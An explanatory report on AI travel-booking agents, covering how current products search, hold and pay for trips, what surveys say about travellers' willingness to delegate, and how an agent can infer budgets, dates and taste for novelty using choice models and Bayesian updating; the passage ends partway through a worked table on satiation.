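# Whether AI travel-planning agents can be trusted to act on a user's preferences, and what delegation to software requires

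## What does an AI travel agent do, and how far do travellers let it act?

An AI travel agent is a program that uses a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to interpret and write ordinary language) to search for and plan trips. Some can also book, pay for and later change a trip in the traveller's name. Human travel agents have long done this work for a fee or commission, and since the 1990s booking sites such as Expedia have let travellers do much of it themselves by filling in a form and picking from a list. With an AI agent, the traveller describes the trip in a sentence or two and the program fills in the forms.

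The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, found in its 2026 passenger survey that 49% of travellers had used AI to plan a trip, according to Gulf News' *Passengers back biometrics, resent visa hurdles* (2026). But few travellers so far let AI spend their money.

### One trip, from search to cancellation

Suppose a traveller in Boston asks an agent for five nights in Lisbon in May. She has to be home by Sunday the 16th, she can spend $1,400 in all, and she would rather not change planes.

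The return date and the spending cap are constraints, which the trip must meet. A flight that lands on Monday is no use to her at any price. Her dislike of connections is a preference, which ranks the acceptable trips and which she can trade against something else. She might accept a stop in Madrid to save $300. She has stated all of these wishes. If the agent also has her past bookings, and concludes from four stays in small old-town hotels that she wants another, it is using an inferred preference, which may be wrong if, for example, her sister chose those hotels. Stated wishes can be unclear too, because people say "no more than $1,400" both when that is all they have and when they merely hope to spend about that much. The agent can ask a clarifying question to learn which she means before there is anything to approve.

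The agent then searches for flights and rooms, discards any that break a constraint, and ranks the rest by the traveller's preferences. So far it has changed nothing outside the conversation, and she can ignore its advice. But she can choose only among the options it shows her, so a poor comparison can already make her miss a better trip.

An agent moves from advising to acting when it places a hold, which, where a seller allows it, reserves a seat or a room for a limited time before payment. The stakes are low because an unused hold lapses, but until then the seller has taken that seat or room off the market for the traveller. Paying is more serious because money leaves her account and the conditions of the fare bind her. If the agent buys a nonrefundable ticket for the wrong weekend, she loses the fare. Booking a hotel room with free cancellation is a reversible action, meaning she can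 undo it at a small, known cost.

Changing a booking means replacing one trip with another and paying the difference in price, often in a hurry because an airline has cancelled a flight. Cancelling is also risky, because once the agent has released a traveller's seat, the traveller may not get it back at the old price.

The agent can stop at any of these steps for confirmation, which is her approval of one specific action after she has seen its terms and before it happens. Delegation is broader, because it gives a person or program the power to choose and act in her name within limits. She can delegate the search and make the purchase herself, or she can tell the agent to buy any nonstop flight under $700 that brings her home by Sunday. In the second case, nobody checks the ticket before the airline charges her, so whether it suits her depends on how well the agent has interpreted what she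 wants.

Trust is a traveller's willingness to let an agent act for her, and trustworthiness is whether the agent deserves it. She may trust an agent that doesn't deserve it or distrust one that does. CNA Luxury's *What Is agentic AI*, a reprint of a New York Times article from late 2025, cited a figure from the travel-industry publisher Skift that over 90% of travellers highly trusted travel information from AI. The same article described false answers from chatbots as a well-documented problem. Surveys measure trust, but finding out whether an agent is trustworthy requires testing what it does.

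### What the products did in late 2026

An AI travel agent can reach an airline or a hotel in two ways. It can operate the website as a person would, by opening a browser, reading each page, clicking menus and typing names. This works on nearly any site and needs no agreement with the owner, which is one reason owners object to it. United Airlines, for example, has barred agents from booking its flights. The agent can also connect directly through an API, an interface that lets one program send structured requests to another. It sends the route and dates, the booking system returns fares and conditions as data, and the agent sends further requests to make the booking.

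Duffel, a British company that sells direct connections to airlines, says a single booking takes dozens of API calls, plus identity checks, payment and ticketing. It claims that direct access is more reliable than browser automation. Duffel has a commercial interest in that claim, but it is plausible, since an agent that clicks through pages can misread a menu, and the travel magazine Afar noted that a fare can expire while the agent is still working. However, an agent that uses a direct connection can book only with the sellers it connects to, which in Duffel's case are about 500 airlines.

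Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in the United States in September 2026, uses both methods. According to PhocusWire, a travel-technology news site, Muse shows live fares on the Duffel route and the user confirms one. A digital wallet from the payments company Stripe then gives the airline a single-use card number, and Duffel issues the ticket under its own agency licence and handles support afterwards. If the user prefers the airline's own site, Muse works through it in a browser and hands control to the user for logins and approvals. The airline handles same-day changes and extra bags, according to Libertatea's *Meta lansează Muse, agentul AI care rezervă biletele de avion*. A single purchase by the Boston traveller through Duffel would therefore involve Meta, Duffel, Stripe and an airline. Duffel's chief executive, Steve Domin, told PhocusWire that Meta is responsible for making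 sure the traveller understands the fare rules.

In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta promised that Muse asks before it makes a purchase and shows a full record of what it has done and plans to do. This promise gives little evidence of how reliably Muse does so in practice. Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent* reported that Muse completes some "low-risk" tasks without approval, and Meta expects it to keep making mistakes. In September, Expedia announced that hotel booking through Muse was "coming soon", according to Travel Noire's *Meta's 'Muse' Is Partnering With Expedia To Bring Hotel Booking To Travelers*.

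OpenAI has moved the other way, towards leaving payment to its partners. In July 2025 it launched an agent for ChatGPT that could plan and book trips, and that October it let Booking.com and Expedia run apps inside the chat. *Travel bookings in the age of ChatGPT apps* (Ionescu and Vorniceanu, 2025) explained that users searched and saw live prices in the conversation, then paid on the partner's site. In March 2026 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that OpenAI was pulling back from its plan for checkout inside ChatGPT because many people researched purchases there but few completed them. Shopify, whose software runs online shops, confirmed that only about a dozen of its millions of merchants had used the feature, according to Infobae's *Acciones de Booking, Expedia y Travelzoo se disparan* (2026).

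Travellers still choose in the chat and pay elsewhere. Dohop (2026), an Icelandic travel-technology company, released a flight-search plugin for ChatGPT in November that sends travellers to the airline's checkout. OpenAI bought Odessia, a start-up with its own AI travel agent, the same month. CIOL's *OpenAI Acquires Travel Startup Odessia as Agentic AI Expands* (2026) reported that OpenAI had announced no new travel product. It also cautioned that the figure of $60 million a year in travel "planned" through Odessia came from the start-up's founder and did not count completed bookings.

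Google's Gemini agent, for paying subscribers, clicks through Google Flights and fills in the passenger form, then asks for permission before it buys. AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, finds a flight and gives a link, but the traveller has to book it. For hotels, however, Google's *3 new ways to plan and book travel in Search* describes how a user in the United States can pick a room, review the cancellation policy and pay with Google Pay without leaving the search page. The hotel or booking site remains the merchant of record, meaning it takes the payment, and it also handles customer service.

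The booking sites have been more cautious with their own assistants. In late 2025 CNA Luxury found that such tools could not yet book independently. Priceline's assistant, Penny, could run several searches at once to find the cheapest winter weekend for a trip to Miami, but Cobus Kok, who was developing it, said the company had no view yet on how much autonomy customers wanted. Kayak's chief executive called software that books and changes travel "a multiyear journey". By late 2026 Afar listed Expedia among the companies building agents that connect directly to airline systems.

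Muse, ChatGPT's travel apps and Google's tools all leave the decision to pay to the traveller. Few people have yet had the chance to delegate a whole trip, so most of what travellers say about it is a guess about a service they have never used.

### What travellers say they would hand over

The most detailed recent figures come from a September 2026 report by Skift Research and the consultancy McKinsey, as covered by Asianet Newsable, which gave no sample size. Respondents were less comfortable with AI handling the later steps of a booking. Some 71% were comfortable with it suggesting ideas and 67% with it narrowing and comparing options, while about half would let it book a flight or hotel, or deal with a disruption during the trip.

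Other surveys have produced much lower numbers. Realtid's *AI ska boka om ditt flyg* reported that in a Booking.com survey of more than 37,000 people, 89% wanted to use AI in planning future trips, 12% were comfortable with it making decisions independently, and only 6% trusted it fully. In an Expedia survey of travellers in the United States, Britain and India, 53% would let AI suggest options and 66% would not trust it to buy or book anything. *The AI Trust Gap*, by Expedia's chief AI and data officer, Xavi Amatriain, gives these results without a sample size. The lowest figure, 2%, is from Skift's own *State of Travel 2025*, as CNA Luxury reported it.

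| Survey | What respondents were agreeing to | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Skift, 2025 | Giving AI autonomy to book or modify plans after human guidance | 2% |
| Booking.com, 2025 | AI making decisions independently | 12% |
| Expedia | Not trusting AI to buy or book anything for them | 66% |
| Skift and McKinsey, 2026 | AI making a flight or hotel booking on their behalf | About half |
| IATA, 2026 | Having used AI for travel planning | 49% |

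Most of the spread comes from the wording. "Autonomy" and "independently" describe an agent that buys without anyone checking the purchase, while "make a booking on my behalf" allows for a final check. Many of those who agreed to the latter probably expected one. In the same Skift and McKinsey survey, 74% preferred to finalise bookings personally, and 52% said the chance to review and modify details before confirmation would build their trust. Only 14% said nothing would persuade them to accept automated booking. In the Lisbon example, the 2% is closest to delegation without confirmation, while the half includes people who would let the agent prepare everything and then confirm the booking themselves.

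Skift had a hand in both figures, but they can't be read as a twenty-five-fold rise in trust within a year or so, because the question changed. Attitudes may have warmed as well, but nobody appears to have asked similar travellers the same question twice. Being "ready" to do something is a stricter standard than being "comfortable" with it, and Expedia's "anything" includes purchases that a traveller might refuse to delegate even if she would let an agent book a cheap hotel room.

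The sponsors matter less here than the wording, but Expedia and Booking.com both sell bookings, and both drew conclusions that suit them. Expedia's Amatriain argued that travellers will stay with trusted travel brands, and Booking.com argued that AI should support human judgment. Neither company had much reason to find that customers were eager to let someone else's agent buy for them.

IATA's 49% is a different kind of figure because it measures how many people have used AI in planning, not how many would let it act. The most common use, at 21%, was searching for flights to a particular destination. According to Nairametrics' *IATA* (2026), the share who had planned with AI ranged from 35% in Europe to 72% in the Middle East.

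News reports disagree about how many travellers IATA surveyed. Afar reported more than 100,000, while Gulf News and AviationPros' *IATA Survey Finds Record Passenger Satisfaction With Airport Biometrics* (2026) both reported more than 10,000. Afar's figure appears to contain an extra zero, since IATA (2025) listed 10,534 respondents for its 2025 survey and between 8,790 and 13,579 for each earlier round since 2018.

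### What travellers do

Counts of actual purchases by AI agents are scarce, and the best one covers rides and food deliveries rather than flights and hotels. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026. AI agents placed 500 of the Uber Eats orders and booked four of the rides, Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reported. That is about one transaction in 635,000. Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, gave the numbers on a call with analysts, according to Expansión's *¿Una IA puede pedir un Uber por ti?* (2026).

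Uber's count of four rides is not a reliable measure of distrust. Agents can order from Uber only in some markets, and the count may miss agents that work through a customer's own browser, because they look like the customer. Ordering a ride also takes only a few taps, so an agent saves almost no time, whereas comparing flights can take an evening. Still, half of travellers say they would let AI book, and the gap between that and four rides is wide enough to leave some doubt about whether stated comfort predicts what travellers will do.

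In Skift and McKinsey's survey, 16% of respondents said they had used an AI tool to complete a booking. That is hard to reconcile with Uber's count or with OpenAI's reported trouble getting people to buy inside ChatGPT. Respondents may have counted bookings where they chose a hotel in a chat and then paid on the hotel's site, which is how most of the products work.

Many in the industry expect travellers' reluctance to fade. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told Afar that AI tools would be quite commonplace for booking flights within three years. Pat Nestor of the hotel group Hyatt, quoted in Asianet Newsable, compared today's unease to the early fear of typing a credit card number into a website. The comparison fits worries about payment, which one-time card numbers may well calm, but it fits worries about the choice of flight less well, because people who first typed in their card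 numbers had still picked their own flights. Skift and McKinsey concluded that the payment process no longer holds travellers back, yet 52% of their respondents felt anxious about making the wrong booking.

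## How can an agent infer a traveller's budget and dates?

Most people who ask software to plan a trip leave out much of what it needs to know. *TripScore* (Qu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 300,000 requests that travellers made in one month through a Trip.com planning tool. Of these, 39.3% gave only destinations and a length of stay, 38.3% were written in the traveller's own words, and only 22.4% came from travellers who ticked conditions on a detailed checklist. For everyone else, an agent must either ask about budget and dates, which takes the traveller's time, or infer them from whatever other information it has.

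### What the agent can read

How much data an agent can access depends on which accounts the traveller has connected. With full access, it could use all of the following.

| Evidence | What it supports | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Stated limits, dates and wishes | "No more than $1,400" may be a limit or a hope |
| Past bookings | Prices she has accepted, and when she tends to travel | Someone else may have paid or chosen |
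| Rejected options | Prices at which she said no | She may have refused for some other reason, or never noticed the option |
| Calendar | Days when she is busy | Many commitments never reach it |
| Email | Events, tickets she already holds, approved leave | An invitation doesn't mean she is going |
| Companions | Extra constraints, such as school terms or a tighter budget | The agent may not know who is coming |

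The wording of a request for one flight can reveal a traveller's general preferences. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context*, a 2022 paper on flight booking, describes an agent that updates its estimate of a user's preferences after each request, taking into account the flights on offer. If a traveller asks for "the cheap one" when the cheap flight leaves at 5 a.m. and the other leaves at noon, she shows that saving money matters more to her than avoiding an early departure. If both flights left at noon, the same words would show only that she prefers to pay less, as almost everyone does.

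### Caps, usual spending and willingness to pay

The Boston traveller has a cap of $1,400 for her whole trip to Lisbon, and her past bookings might show that she usually pays about $130 a night for a room. The agent can't infer from either figure the most extra she would pay to avoid changing planes, which is her willingness to pay for a nonstop flight.

A traveller's usual spending can mislead an agent because it depends on where she has been and what rooms cost there. The $130 a night she paid in Cleveland is a poor guide to what she would pay in Lisbon in May. An agent that used her average as a budget would overspend in cheap cities and book bad rooms in expensive ones. Her average also doesn't show the most she would pay. If she paid $130 for a room, it was worth at least that much to her, but she might have paid $200. The agent can infer an upper limit from the prices she refuses.

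A cap applies to the traveller's total spending. Suppose she would pay up to $300 to avoid a stop in Madrid, and the nonstop flight costs $250 more. The nonstop is worth the extra money to her, but if it brings the whole trip to $1,450, which is $50 over her cap, the agent has to save $50 elsewhere, perhaps by booking a cheaper room, or check with her.

The opposite mistake is to treat a loose wish as a strict limit. Qu and colleagues tested planners that rely on a solver, a program that searches for a plan satisfying every rule on a list. When requests were in travellers' own words, one of these planners produced a plan that passed the basic format checks less than 2% of the time. According to the paper, this was mainly because the planners turned ambiguous wishes into hard constraints, which left them too little room to plan.

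### What one choice reveals about the value of an hour

Random-utility models are a standard method in economics for inferring preferences from choices. In these models, each option's value to the traveller has one part that depends on things an analyst can measure, such as price and duration, and another that depends on things the analyst can't see, such as a friend's offer of a lift from one of the airports. The traveller picks the option with the highest total value, but because the analyst sees only part of that value, the model gives each option a probability of being chosen.

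The economist Daniel McFadden set out the most common discrete choice model, the logit model, in a Berkeley working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (1972). His *Quantal Choice Analysis* (1976) surveys the wider field, including models that infer preferences from observed choices. Kenneth Train's *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* is a widely used textbook on these models. Small's *Fundamentals of Economic Demand Modeling* (2005) derives the logit model from random utility and illustrates it with transport, where planners have long used it to estimate what people will pay for a faster journey.

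For a flight, the simplest version of the measurable part is:

V = −a(price) − b(hours)

Here a is the value the traveller loses with each extra pound of fare, and b is the value she loses with each extra hour of travel. Dividing b by a gives the number of pounds that one hour is worth to her. If the unseen parts are independent of each other and follow what statisticians call an extreme-value distribution, the probability that she picks flight B over flight A is:

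P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(V(A) − V(B)))

A different traveller is flying from London. Flight A costs £180 and takes six hours with a connection. Flight B costs £260 and takes three hours. She books B, paying £80 more to save three hours. If only price and time matter to her, an hour is worth at least £80 ÷ 3, or about £27.

Now suppose that a is 0.02 and b is 0.8, so that an hour is worth £40 to her. Flight A has a value of −(0.02 × 180) − (0.8 × 6) = −8.4, and flight B has a value of −(0.02 × 260) − (0.8 × 3) = −7.6. B's value is higher by 0.8, so the formula gives a probability of 0.69 that she picks it. The other 31% of the time she takes the slower flight for reasons outside the model, even though each hour saved would cost her £27, less than it is worth to her.

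The sizes of a and b matter as well as their ratio. If both were twice as large, an hour would still be worth £40, but the probability of B would rise to 0.83. Larger coefficients describe a traveller whose choices depend more on price and time and less on things the agent can't see.

A month later she refuses to pay £150 to save the same three hours. On the simple reading, she now values an hour at less than £50 (£150 ÷ 3). Together, the two choices seem to put the value she places on an hour between £27 and £50.

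### Updating after each choice

The range of £27 to £50 is more precise than two choices can justify, because either choice could have had an unseen cause. With Bayes' rule, the agent can allow for this by changing the probability of each value rather than ruling any out. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule for flight choices. The agent starts with a probability for each set of preferences the traveller might have. After each choice, it multiplies that probability by the chance that someone with those preferences would have chosen as she did, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

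Suppose the agent considers only three values for an hour, £20, £40 and £60, and begins by treating them as equally likely. With a held at 0.02, the logit formula gives these results:

| Value of an hour | At the start | After she pays £80 for three hours | After she also refuses to pay £150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | 33% | 20% | 31% |
| £40 | 33% | 35% | 40% |
| £60 | 33% | 45% | 28% |

After both choices, £40 is the best guess, but there is still about a 60% chance that one of the other two figures is right. An agent that wrote "values time at £40 an hour" in her file would discard most of what it should remember about its own uncertainty.

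More choices would help, especially ones near the point where the traveller would switch from one option to the other. If she declined to pay £600 to save three hours, the agent would learn very little, because nearly everyone would decline.

### When a past booking misleads

The calculation assumes that the traveller weighed her own money against her own time, and booking records often don't show whether she did. If her employer paid for flight B, the extra £80 cost her nothing. The booking then shows only that she prefers three hours of travel to six, and sets no minimum on what she would pay herself to save the time. An agent that learned from a year of her business trips could spend far too much on her family holiday.

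If a companion chose the flight, the booking reflects the companion's preferences or a compromise with the traveller. Old bookings are also a poor guide after a change in income. A traveller who took overnight buses as a student may pay for nonstop flights once she has a salary, so an agent should give more weight to recent bookings, and rely less on all past bookings after a change of job.

Options she never saw are harder to detect. Suppose another website had a six-hour flight for £120 on the day she paid £260 for flight B. An agent that looked up old fares and assumed she had turned that flight down would conclude that she paid £140 to save three hours, or about £47 an hour. Her real choice supports only £27 an hour. The agent can also make the opposite error, inferring that she doesn't mind long journeys when she booked a six-hour flight only because no faster one appeared on her screen.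 It therefore needs a record of what she saw as well as what she bought.

Even with perfect records, the straight-line formula may be too simple. *Specification of a Model to Measure the Value of Travel Time Savings* (Fosgerau, 2005) analysed an experiment in which users of four kinds of public transport traded time against cost. The results led Fosgerau to reject a model in which each extra unit of money or time always counts the same, in favour of one based on the logarithm of willingness to pay. This is a reason for an agent to be careful about applying an hourly figure from short flights within Europe to a flight to Sydney.

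Dividing b by a also becomes unstable when a is small. If b is 0.8 and a is 0.001, as it might be for someone whose employer usually pays, an hour appears to be worth £800. Carson and Czajkowski (2019) argued that this is a serious flaw, because the standard error of the ratio is undefined whenever the data leave some chance that a is close to zero. Other choice modellers have replied that this argument rests on misconceptions. Whoever is right, an agent with only a handful of bookings to learn from could still arrive at an estimate like £800, and a sensible agent would not act on it.

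### Fixed dates, habits and flexibility

Some dates are constraints. A wedding takes place on one day, a visa limits the dates of a visit and sometimes the number of days, and a parent travelling with school-age children usually has to keep to the school holidays. An agent can work out the holiday dates if it knows which school the children attend, and it can infer other limits that the traveller hasn't mentioned. The Boston traveller wants five nights in Lisbon and must be home by Sunday the 16th, so she has to check in by Tuesday the 11th and, if she flies overnight, leave Boston by Monday the 10th.

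A habit is harder to interpret. Suppose the London traveller has flown on a Friday evening every month for a year. She may be unable to leave work earlier in the week, or she may simply like Fridays. The logit model can help to separate these explanations if it includes a third term:

V = −a(price) − b(hours) − c(days moved)

Dividing c by a gives the saving she would need to move her trip by a day. If Friday's flight costs £200 and Thursday's costs £140, and she takes Thursday's, then she needs a saving of less than £60. If she pays for Friday, she needs at least £60, or may be unable to travel on Thursday at all. Ten more Friday bookings in weeks when both flights cost the same would confirm that she prefers Fridays, but not how much she would need to save to move. Small and Verhoef (2007), in *The Economics of Urban Transportation*, model people's choice of what time of day to travel in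 much the same way as their choice of route or means of transport.

How flexible a traveller is depends on the trip as well as the person. If someone moved a beach holiday by a week to save £100, that doesn't mean she can change the dates of a trip to her sister's wedding.

An empty calendar is weak evidence that a traveller is free, because people leave so much out of their calendars. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent starts by assuming a 50% chance that she is free on a certain weekend. If she is free, her calendar will be empty 95% of the time. If she is busy, it will still be empty 40% of the time, because she remembers some plans without writing them down and keeps others on a family calendar that the agent can't open. By Bayes' rule, an empty weekend then raises the probability that she is free to about 70%. If she uses the calendar mainly for work, so that 80% of her busy weekends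 look empty, the probability rises only to 54%. Buying a nonrefundable ticket on a 54% chance would almost always be reckless.

A calendar shows much more reliably when a traveller is busy than when she can travel. People rarely record events that aren't happening, although an entry may be a tentative plan or belong to someone else in the household. Even when she has nothing scheduled, she may need her manager to approve leave, or may want a weekend at home.

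### Profiles, memory and conversation

A language model doesn't carry information about a traveller from one conversation to the next unless the software around it stores that information and supplies it again. The software can keep a profile, a short list of facts and preferences that it adds to the model's instructions each time. It can also search a stored record of past conversations and bookings and retrieve whatever seems relevant to the new trip. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents*, a 2026 survey of the field, describes both methods, along with systems that convert a user's behaviour into a structured set of preferences.

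Gao and Wu (2026), in *LLMs for Human Mobility*, describe TravelPlanner+, a test that gives the planner a model of the user's preferences. Plans that used this model satisfied the user's preferences better than generic plans did. Gao and Wu also describe TravelAgent, a planner that keeps a memory so it can adapt to the same traveller over time.

What the software retrieves matters as much as what it stores. *From Profiling to Synthesis*, a 2026 paper on personalised agents, presents a system that first writes several search queries suited to the task. For a purchase, some queries look for cost trade-offs and others for repeated choices. The system then extracts what the user asked for, corrected, rejected, repeatedly chose or recently changed, and it gives explicit feedback more weight than patterns in behaviour. This makes sense for travel. If a traveller has written "never book me through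 Frankfurt again", the agent should follow that instruction despite her three earlier bookings through Frankfurt.

A traveller can easily read and correct a profile, but a summary can omit the details needed to interpret her past choices. "Prefers nonstop, pays about £260" leaves out who paid, what else was on offer and how long ago it was. A more useful entry would record that in March she paid £260 of her own money for a three-hour flight after seeing a six-hour one for £180. The agent could then weigh price against flight time again when her circumstances change.

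An agent can also draw on the current conversation. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?*, a 2025 benchmark with three tasks, found that language models can generally uncover a user's unstated preferences through conversation, though success varied considerably by task.

### How well models learn from records

*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can learn a user's preferences from their flight choices. In each of five rounds, a model recommended one of three flights, which differed in price, duration, stops and departure time. It was then told which flight the user wanted. The users were 624 computer-generated profiles with fixed preferences, so the researchers could compare each model with an exact Bayesian calculation. They measured accuracy on new sets of flights, where random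 guessing would be right a third of the time.

The Bayesian calculation's accuracy rose from 58% after one round to 81% after five. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 45% to 51%, and GPT-4.1 Mini from 40% to 42%. Llama 3 70B did best among the untrained models, reaching 58%. People who played the assistant improved from 39% to 47%. Neither extending the test to 30 rounds nor asking the models to reason step by step made a meaningful difference to their accuracy. All of these models are old by late-2026 standards, and Qiu and colleagues left open whether newer models trained to reason at length would need the same help.

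Training did help. The researchers trained two versions of each of three smaller models, one on the Bayesian calculation's recommendations, including its early mistakes, and the other on the correct answers. For Google's Gemma 2 9B, accuracy after five rounds rose from 37% to 76% with the Bayesian recommendations and to 61% with the correct answers. A model trained only on correct answers gets no examples of how to guess well when there is little evidence. The improvement also carried over to hotels, which were not in the training data.

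Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined the same Gemma models and found that the version trained on Bayesian recommendations agreed with the exact calculation 84% of the time, against 69% for the version trained on correct answers. They also used the models' internal activity to estimate what each had inferred about the user. The version trained on correct answers held more information about the user's preferences than it used in its recommendations. This fits a result from Qiu and colleagues, who asked models to rate a user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5 and then calculated the best flight from those ratings. That generally worked better than asking the models for a recommendation. A travel-planning agent could likewise have the language model estimate preferences and leave the arithmetic to ordinary software.

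Tsvilodub and colleagues also replaced some of the users' choices with random ones. Replacing one choice in five made no significant difference to the trained models, but replacing three in five reduced their accuracy. A single booking that a companion made may therefore do little harm. A long run of trips at an employer's expense is probably worse than random noise, because those bookings all mislead the agent in the same direction.

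Real people were harder to predict than computer-generated ones. Qiu and colleagues asked 500 participants to state their preferences and then choose flights, and many chose flights that didn't match what they had said. Even the exact calculation was much less accurate for them. The untrained models did surprisingly well from the start but did not improve with more choices. Qiu and colleagues attribute this to tastes that most people share, such as liking cheaper flights. Van Steenkiste and Linzen (2026) note in *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* that models without special training often assume everyone wants the cheapest option. An agent that assumed this would please many travellers without having learned anything about them, and would keep failing those willing to pay £80 to save three hours.

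Longer and messier histories are a harder test. *Behavior2Trip* (Cheng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an average of about 40 past clicks, favourites and bookings, then asked for a complete travel plan. On the hardest tasks, only 0.5% of GPT-4.1's plans met every condition, and the best model the researchers trained for the purpose reached 5%. These figures reflect poor planning as well as poor inference, because a plan also failed if, for example, it wasn't logically feasible. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 met about 22% of the individual conditions that concerned the user's preferences.

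The same study estimated how many questions a user's history can replace. Without a history, a trained model needed about two rounds of clarification on easy tasks and five on hard ones to match its performance with one, which was a pass rate of only about 5%. The histories were also tidier than real ones. A language model generated them from preference patterns in real logs and put irrelevant items only among the clicks, so every booking matched the user's preferences. Real histories can include bookings that don't, such as a trip an employer paid for or a hotel a relative chose.

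When an agent has no useful record of a traveller's preferences, its choices depend on the language model's own biases. In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) gave 28 models pairs of New York hotels and asked which one they would book, without describing the traveller. He fitted a logit model to their answers, as an economist would for human customers. Across the same tasks, GPT-5.4 chose rooms that cost an average of $247 a night, while Phi-4 Mini's averaged $393. Among the 20 models with reliable estimates, the implied willingness to pay for one extra point on a ten-point review scale ranged from $68 to $1,071 at a price of $250 a night. Studies of human bookings put it at no more than about $61, though they measured it in different ways and Kireyev did not test people on the same hotels.

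Small changes in the instructions had large effects on these amounts. When Kireyev added a brief description of a client, all six models he retested put more weight on quality, and the dollar value Gemma 2 9B placed on a review point rose from $70 to $215. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Phi-4 Mini's value from $1,020 to $147. A traveller who says nothing about price could therefore get a much more expensive room because a developer chose a different model or reworded a prompt.

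## How can an agent tell whether a traveller wants somewhere new or somewhere familiar?

A holiday can change a traveller's wish to go somewhere new, either by satisfying it or by leaving her bored with the place she visited, whereas her budget usually stays much the same. Most people take only a few holidays a year, so an agent has little data on a preference that can change with every trip. The data are also ambiguous, since someone who loves a place and someone who can't afford to go anywhere else may have identical booking records.

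### Five summers in one town

Suppose a family has gone to the same seaside town five summers running. They may love the town, or it may be the only place they can afford, because the children are free only in August, when prices are highest. Suppose also that the chance of a return in any one summer is 80% under either explanation. By Bayes' rule, each return multiplies the odds between the two explanations by 0.8 ÷ 0.8, which is 1, so an agent that began by thinking them equally likely should still think so however many times the family returns.

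The family's record makes random choice unlikely. If they had picked at random each year from four towns, the chance of choosing this one every time would be about one in a thousand, compared with about one in three under either of the other explanations. The agent can also predict that they will probably go back next summer if nothing changes, but it can't tell whether they would welcome a suggestion to go somewhere else.

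The agent can learn much more from a choice made after the constraint lifts. Suppose the youngest child leaves school and the family can travel in June, when other towns are affordable. If they love the usual town, the chance that they return is still 80%, but if only dates and money brought them there, it might fall to 20%. A return would raise the probability that they love the town from 50% to 80%, and a trip elsewhere would lower it to 20%. The agent might also find evidence in older records, such as a summer when the family paid sharply higher prices in the town although another resort was cheaper.

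The agent could ask, "If you could go anywhere for the same price, in any month, would you go back?" Suppose half of families love the town they usually visit and half are stuck with it, and that 90% of the first group and 30% of the second would say yes. A yes then raises the probability that a family loves the town from 50% to 75%, and a no lowers it to about 13%. However, the answer may be wrong, because people often misjudge how much they will enjoy a repeat visit.

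### Types of tourist, and reasons to return

Tourism researchers once hoped to sort travellers by how much novelty they wanted. In 1972 the sociologist Erik Cohen described four types. The organised mass tourist buys a package and keeps to its itinerary, and the individual mass tourist follows the same routes with more freedom. The explorer leaves those routes but still wants comfortable lodging, while the drifter tries to live as local people do. At about the same time, the market researcher Stanley Plog proposed a personality scale that runs from "psychocentric" travellers, who prefer familiar places, to "allocentric" travellers, who look for new ones, with most people somewhere in between.

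*A new perspective on the Plog psychographic system* (Litvin and Smith, 2016) confirmed some of the behaviour that Plog attributed to his types. But the vast majority of its sample's trips went to destinations at the psychocentric end of the scale, whatever the traveller's own type. One plausible reason is that adventurous people also have small children, short holidays and limited money. An agent could give each new user a short quiz to identify their type and choose destinations from the result, but the quiz might measure what they would like to do fairly well and still be a poor guide to what they will book.

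Circumstances can also change the travel plans of all the types at once. Litvin, Guttentag and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting and Extending*, found that as the Covid pandemic wore on, more and more people in all three of Plog's categories started planning trips again. Cohen himself (1979), in *Rethinking the sociology of tourism*, criticised universal models of tourism and argued for several typologies.

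In 1984 Richard Gitelson and John Crompton identified five reasons people return to a holiday destination. Some wanted to reduce the risk of a disappointing holiday, and some expected to meet people like themselves. Others were emotionally attached to the place, wanted to bring someone else to see it, or wanted to see what they had missed the first time. A person who returns for what she missed is looking for something new, even though her booking record shows the same town twice. An agent that concludes from this record that she prefers the familiar would suggest last year's restaurants when she wants to visit an island she didn't get to.

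Some repeat visits may involve hardly any choice. *The Purchase Involvement of Repeat Visitors to a Destination Resort* drew on research into habitual purchases to study how much thought returning holidaymakers give to the decision. A family that books the same week in the same town every January out of habit may never have compared it with anywhere else. If so, its bookings are weak evidence of how it would rank the alternatives.

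Novelty can also mean several things. In 1992 Tae-Hee Lee and John Crompton published a questionnaire that measured four kinds: thrill, change from routine, relief from boredom, and surprise. Kim (2024) used the same four in *The Moderating Roles of Multidimensional Novelty-Seeking Behaviors on Destination Images* to study people's intentions to revisit a destination. Researchers have still not settled on a definition, according to the review *Progress on novelty in tourism*. An office worker can get a change from routine in a town she has visited five times, and she may hate surprises. "Do you want somewhere new?" is therefore a vague question. An agent would learn more by asking whether she wants a place she hasn't seen or just a change from routine.

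### How appeal falls and recovers

Even a traveller with stable tastes can want different things in different years. Economists use "satiation" to mean the drop in enjoyment after having a lot of something recently. *A Dynamic Attribute Satiation Model of Variety-Seeking Behavior* (McAlister, 1982) proposes that each experience adds to a stock of what a person has recently had. This stock makes more of the same less appealing, but it shrinks with time, so the appeal recovers.

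A simplified version for holidays is:

appeal = base appeal − 5 × (remaining stock)

Suppose a beach holiday has a base appeal of 10 and a mountain holiday 8, and each trip adds 1 to the stock for that kind of holiday. One traveller keeps half of her stock after a year, and another keeps a fifth. Each picks the more appealing holiday every summer.

| Summer | Half the stock left after a year | A fifth left after a year |
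|---|---|---|
| First | Beach 10, mountains 8: she picks the beach | Beach 10, mountains 8: she picks the beach |
| Second | Beach 7.5, mountains 8: she picks the mountains | Beach 9, mountains 8: she picks the beach |
| Third | Beach 8.8, mountains 5.5: she picks the beach | Beach 8.8, mountains 8: she picks the beach |

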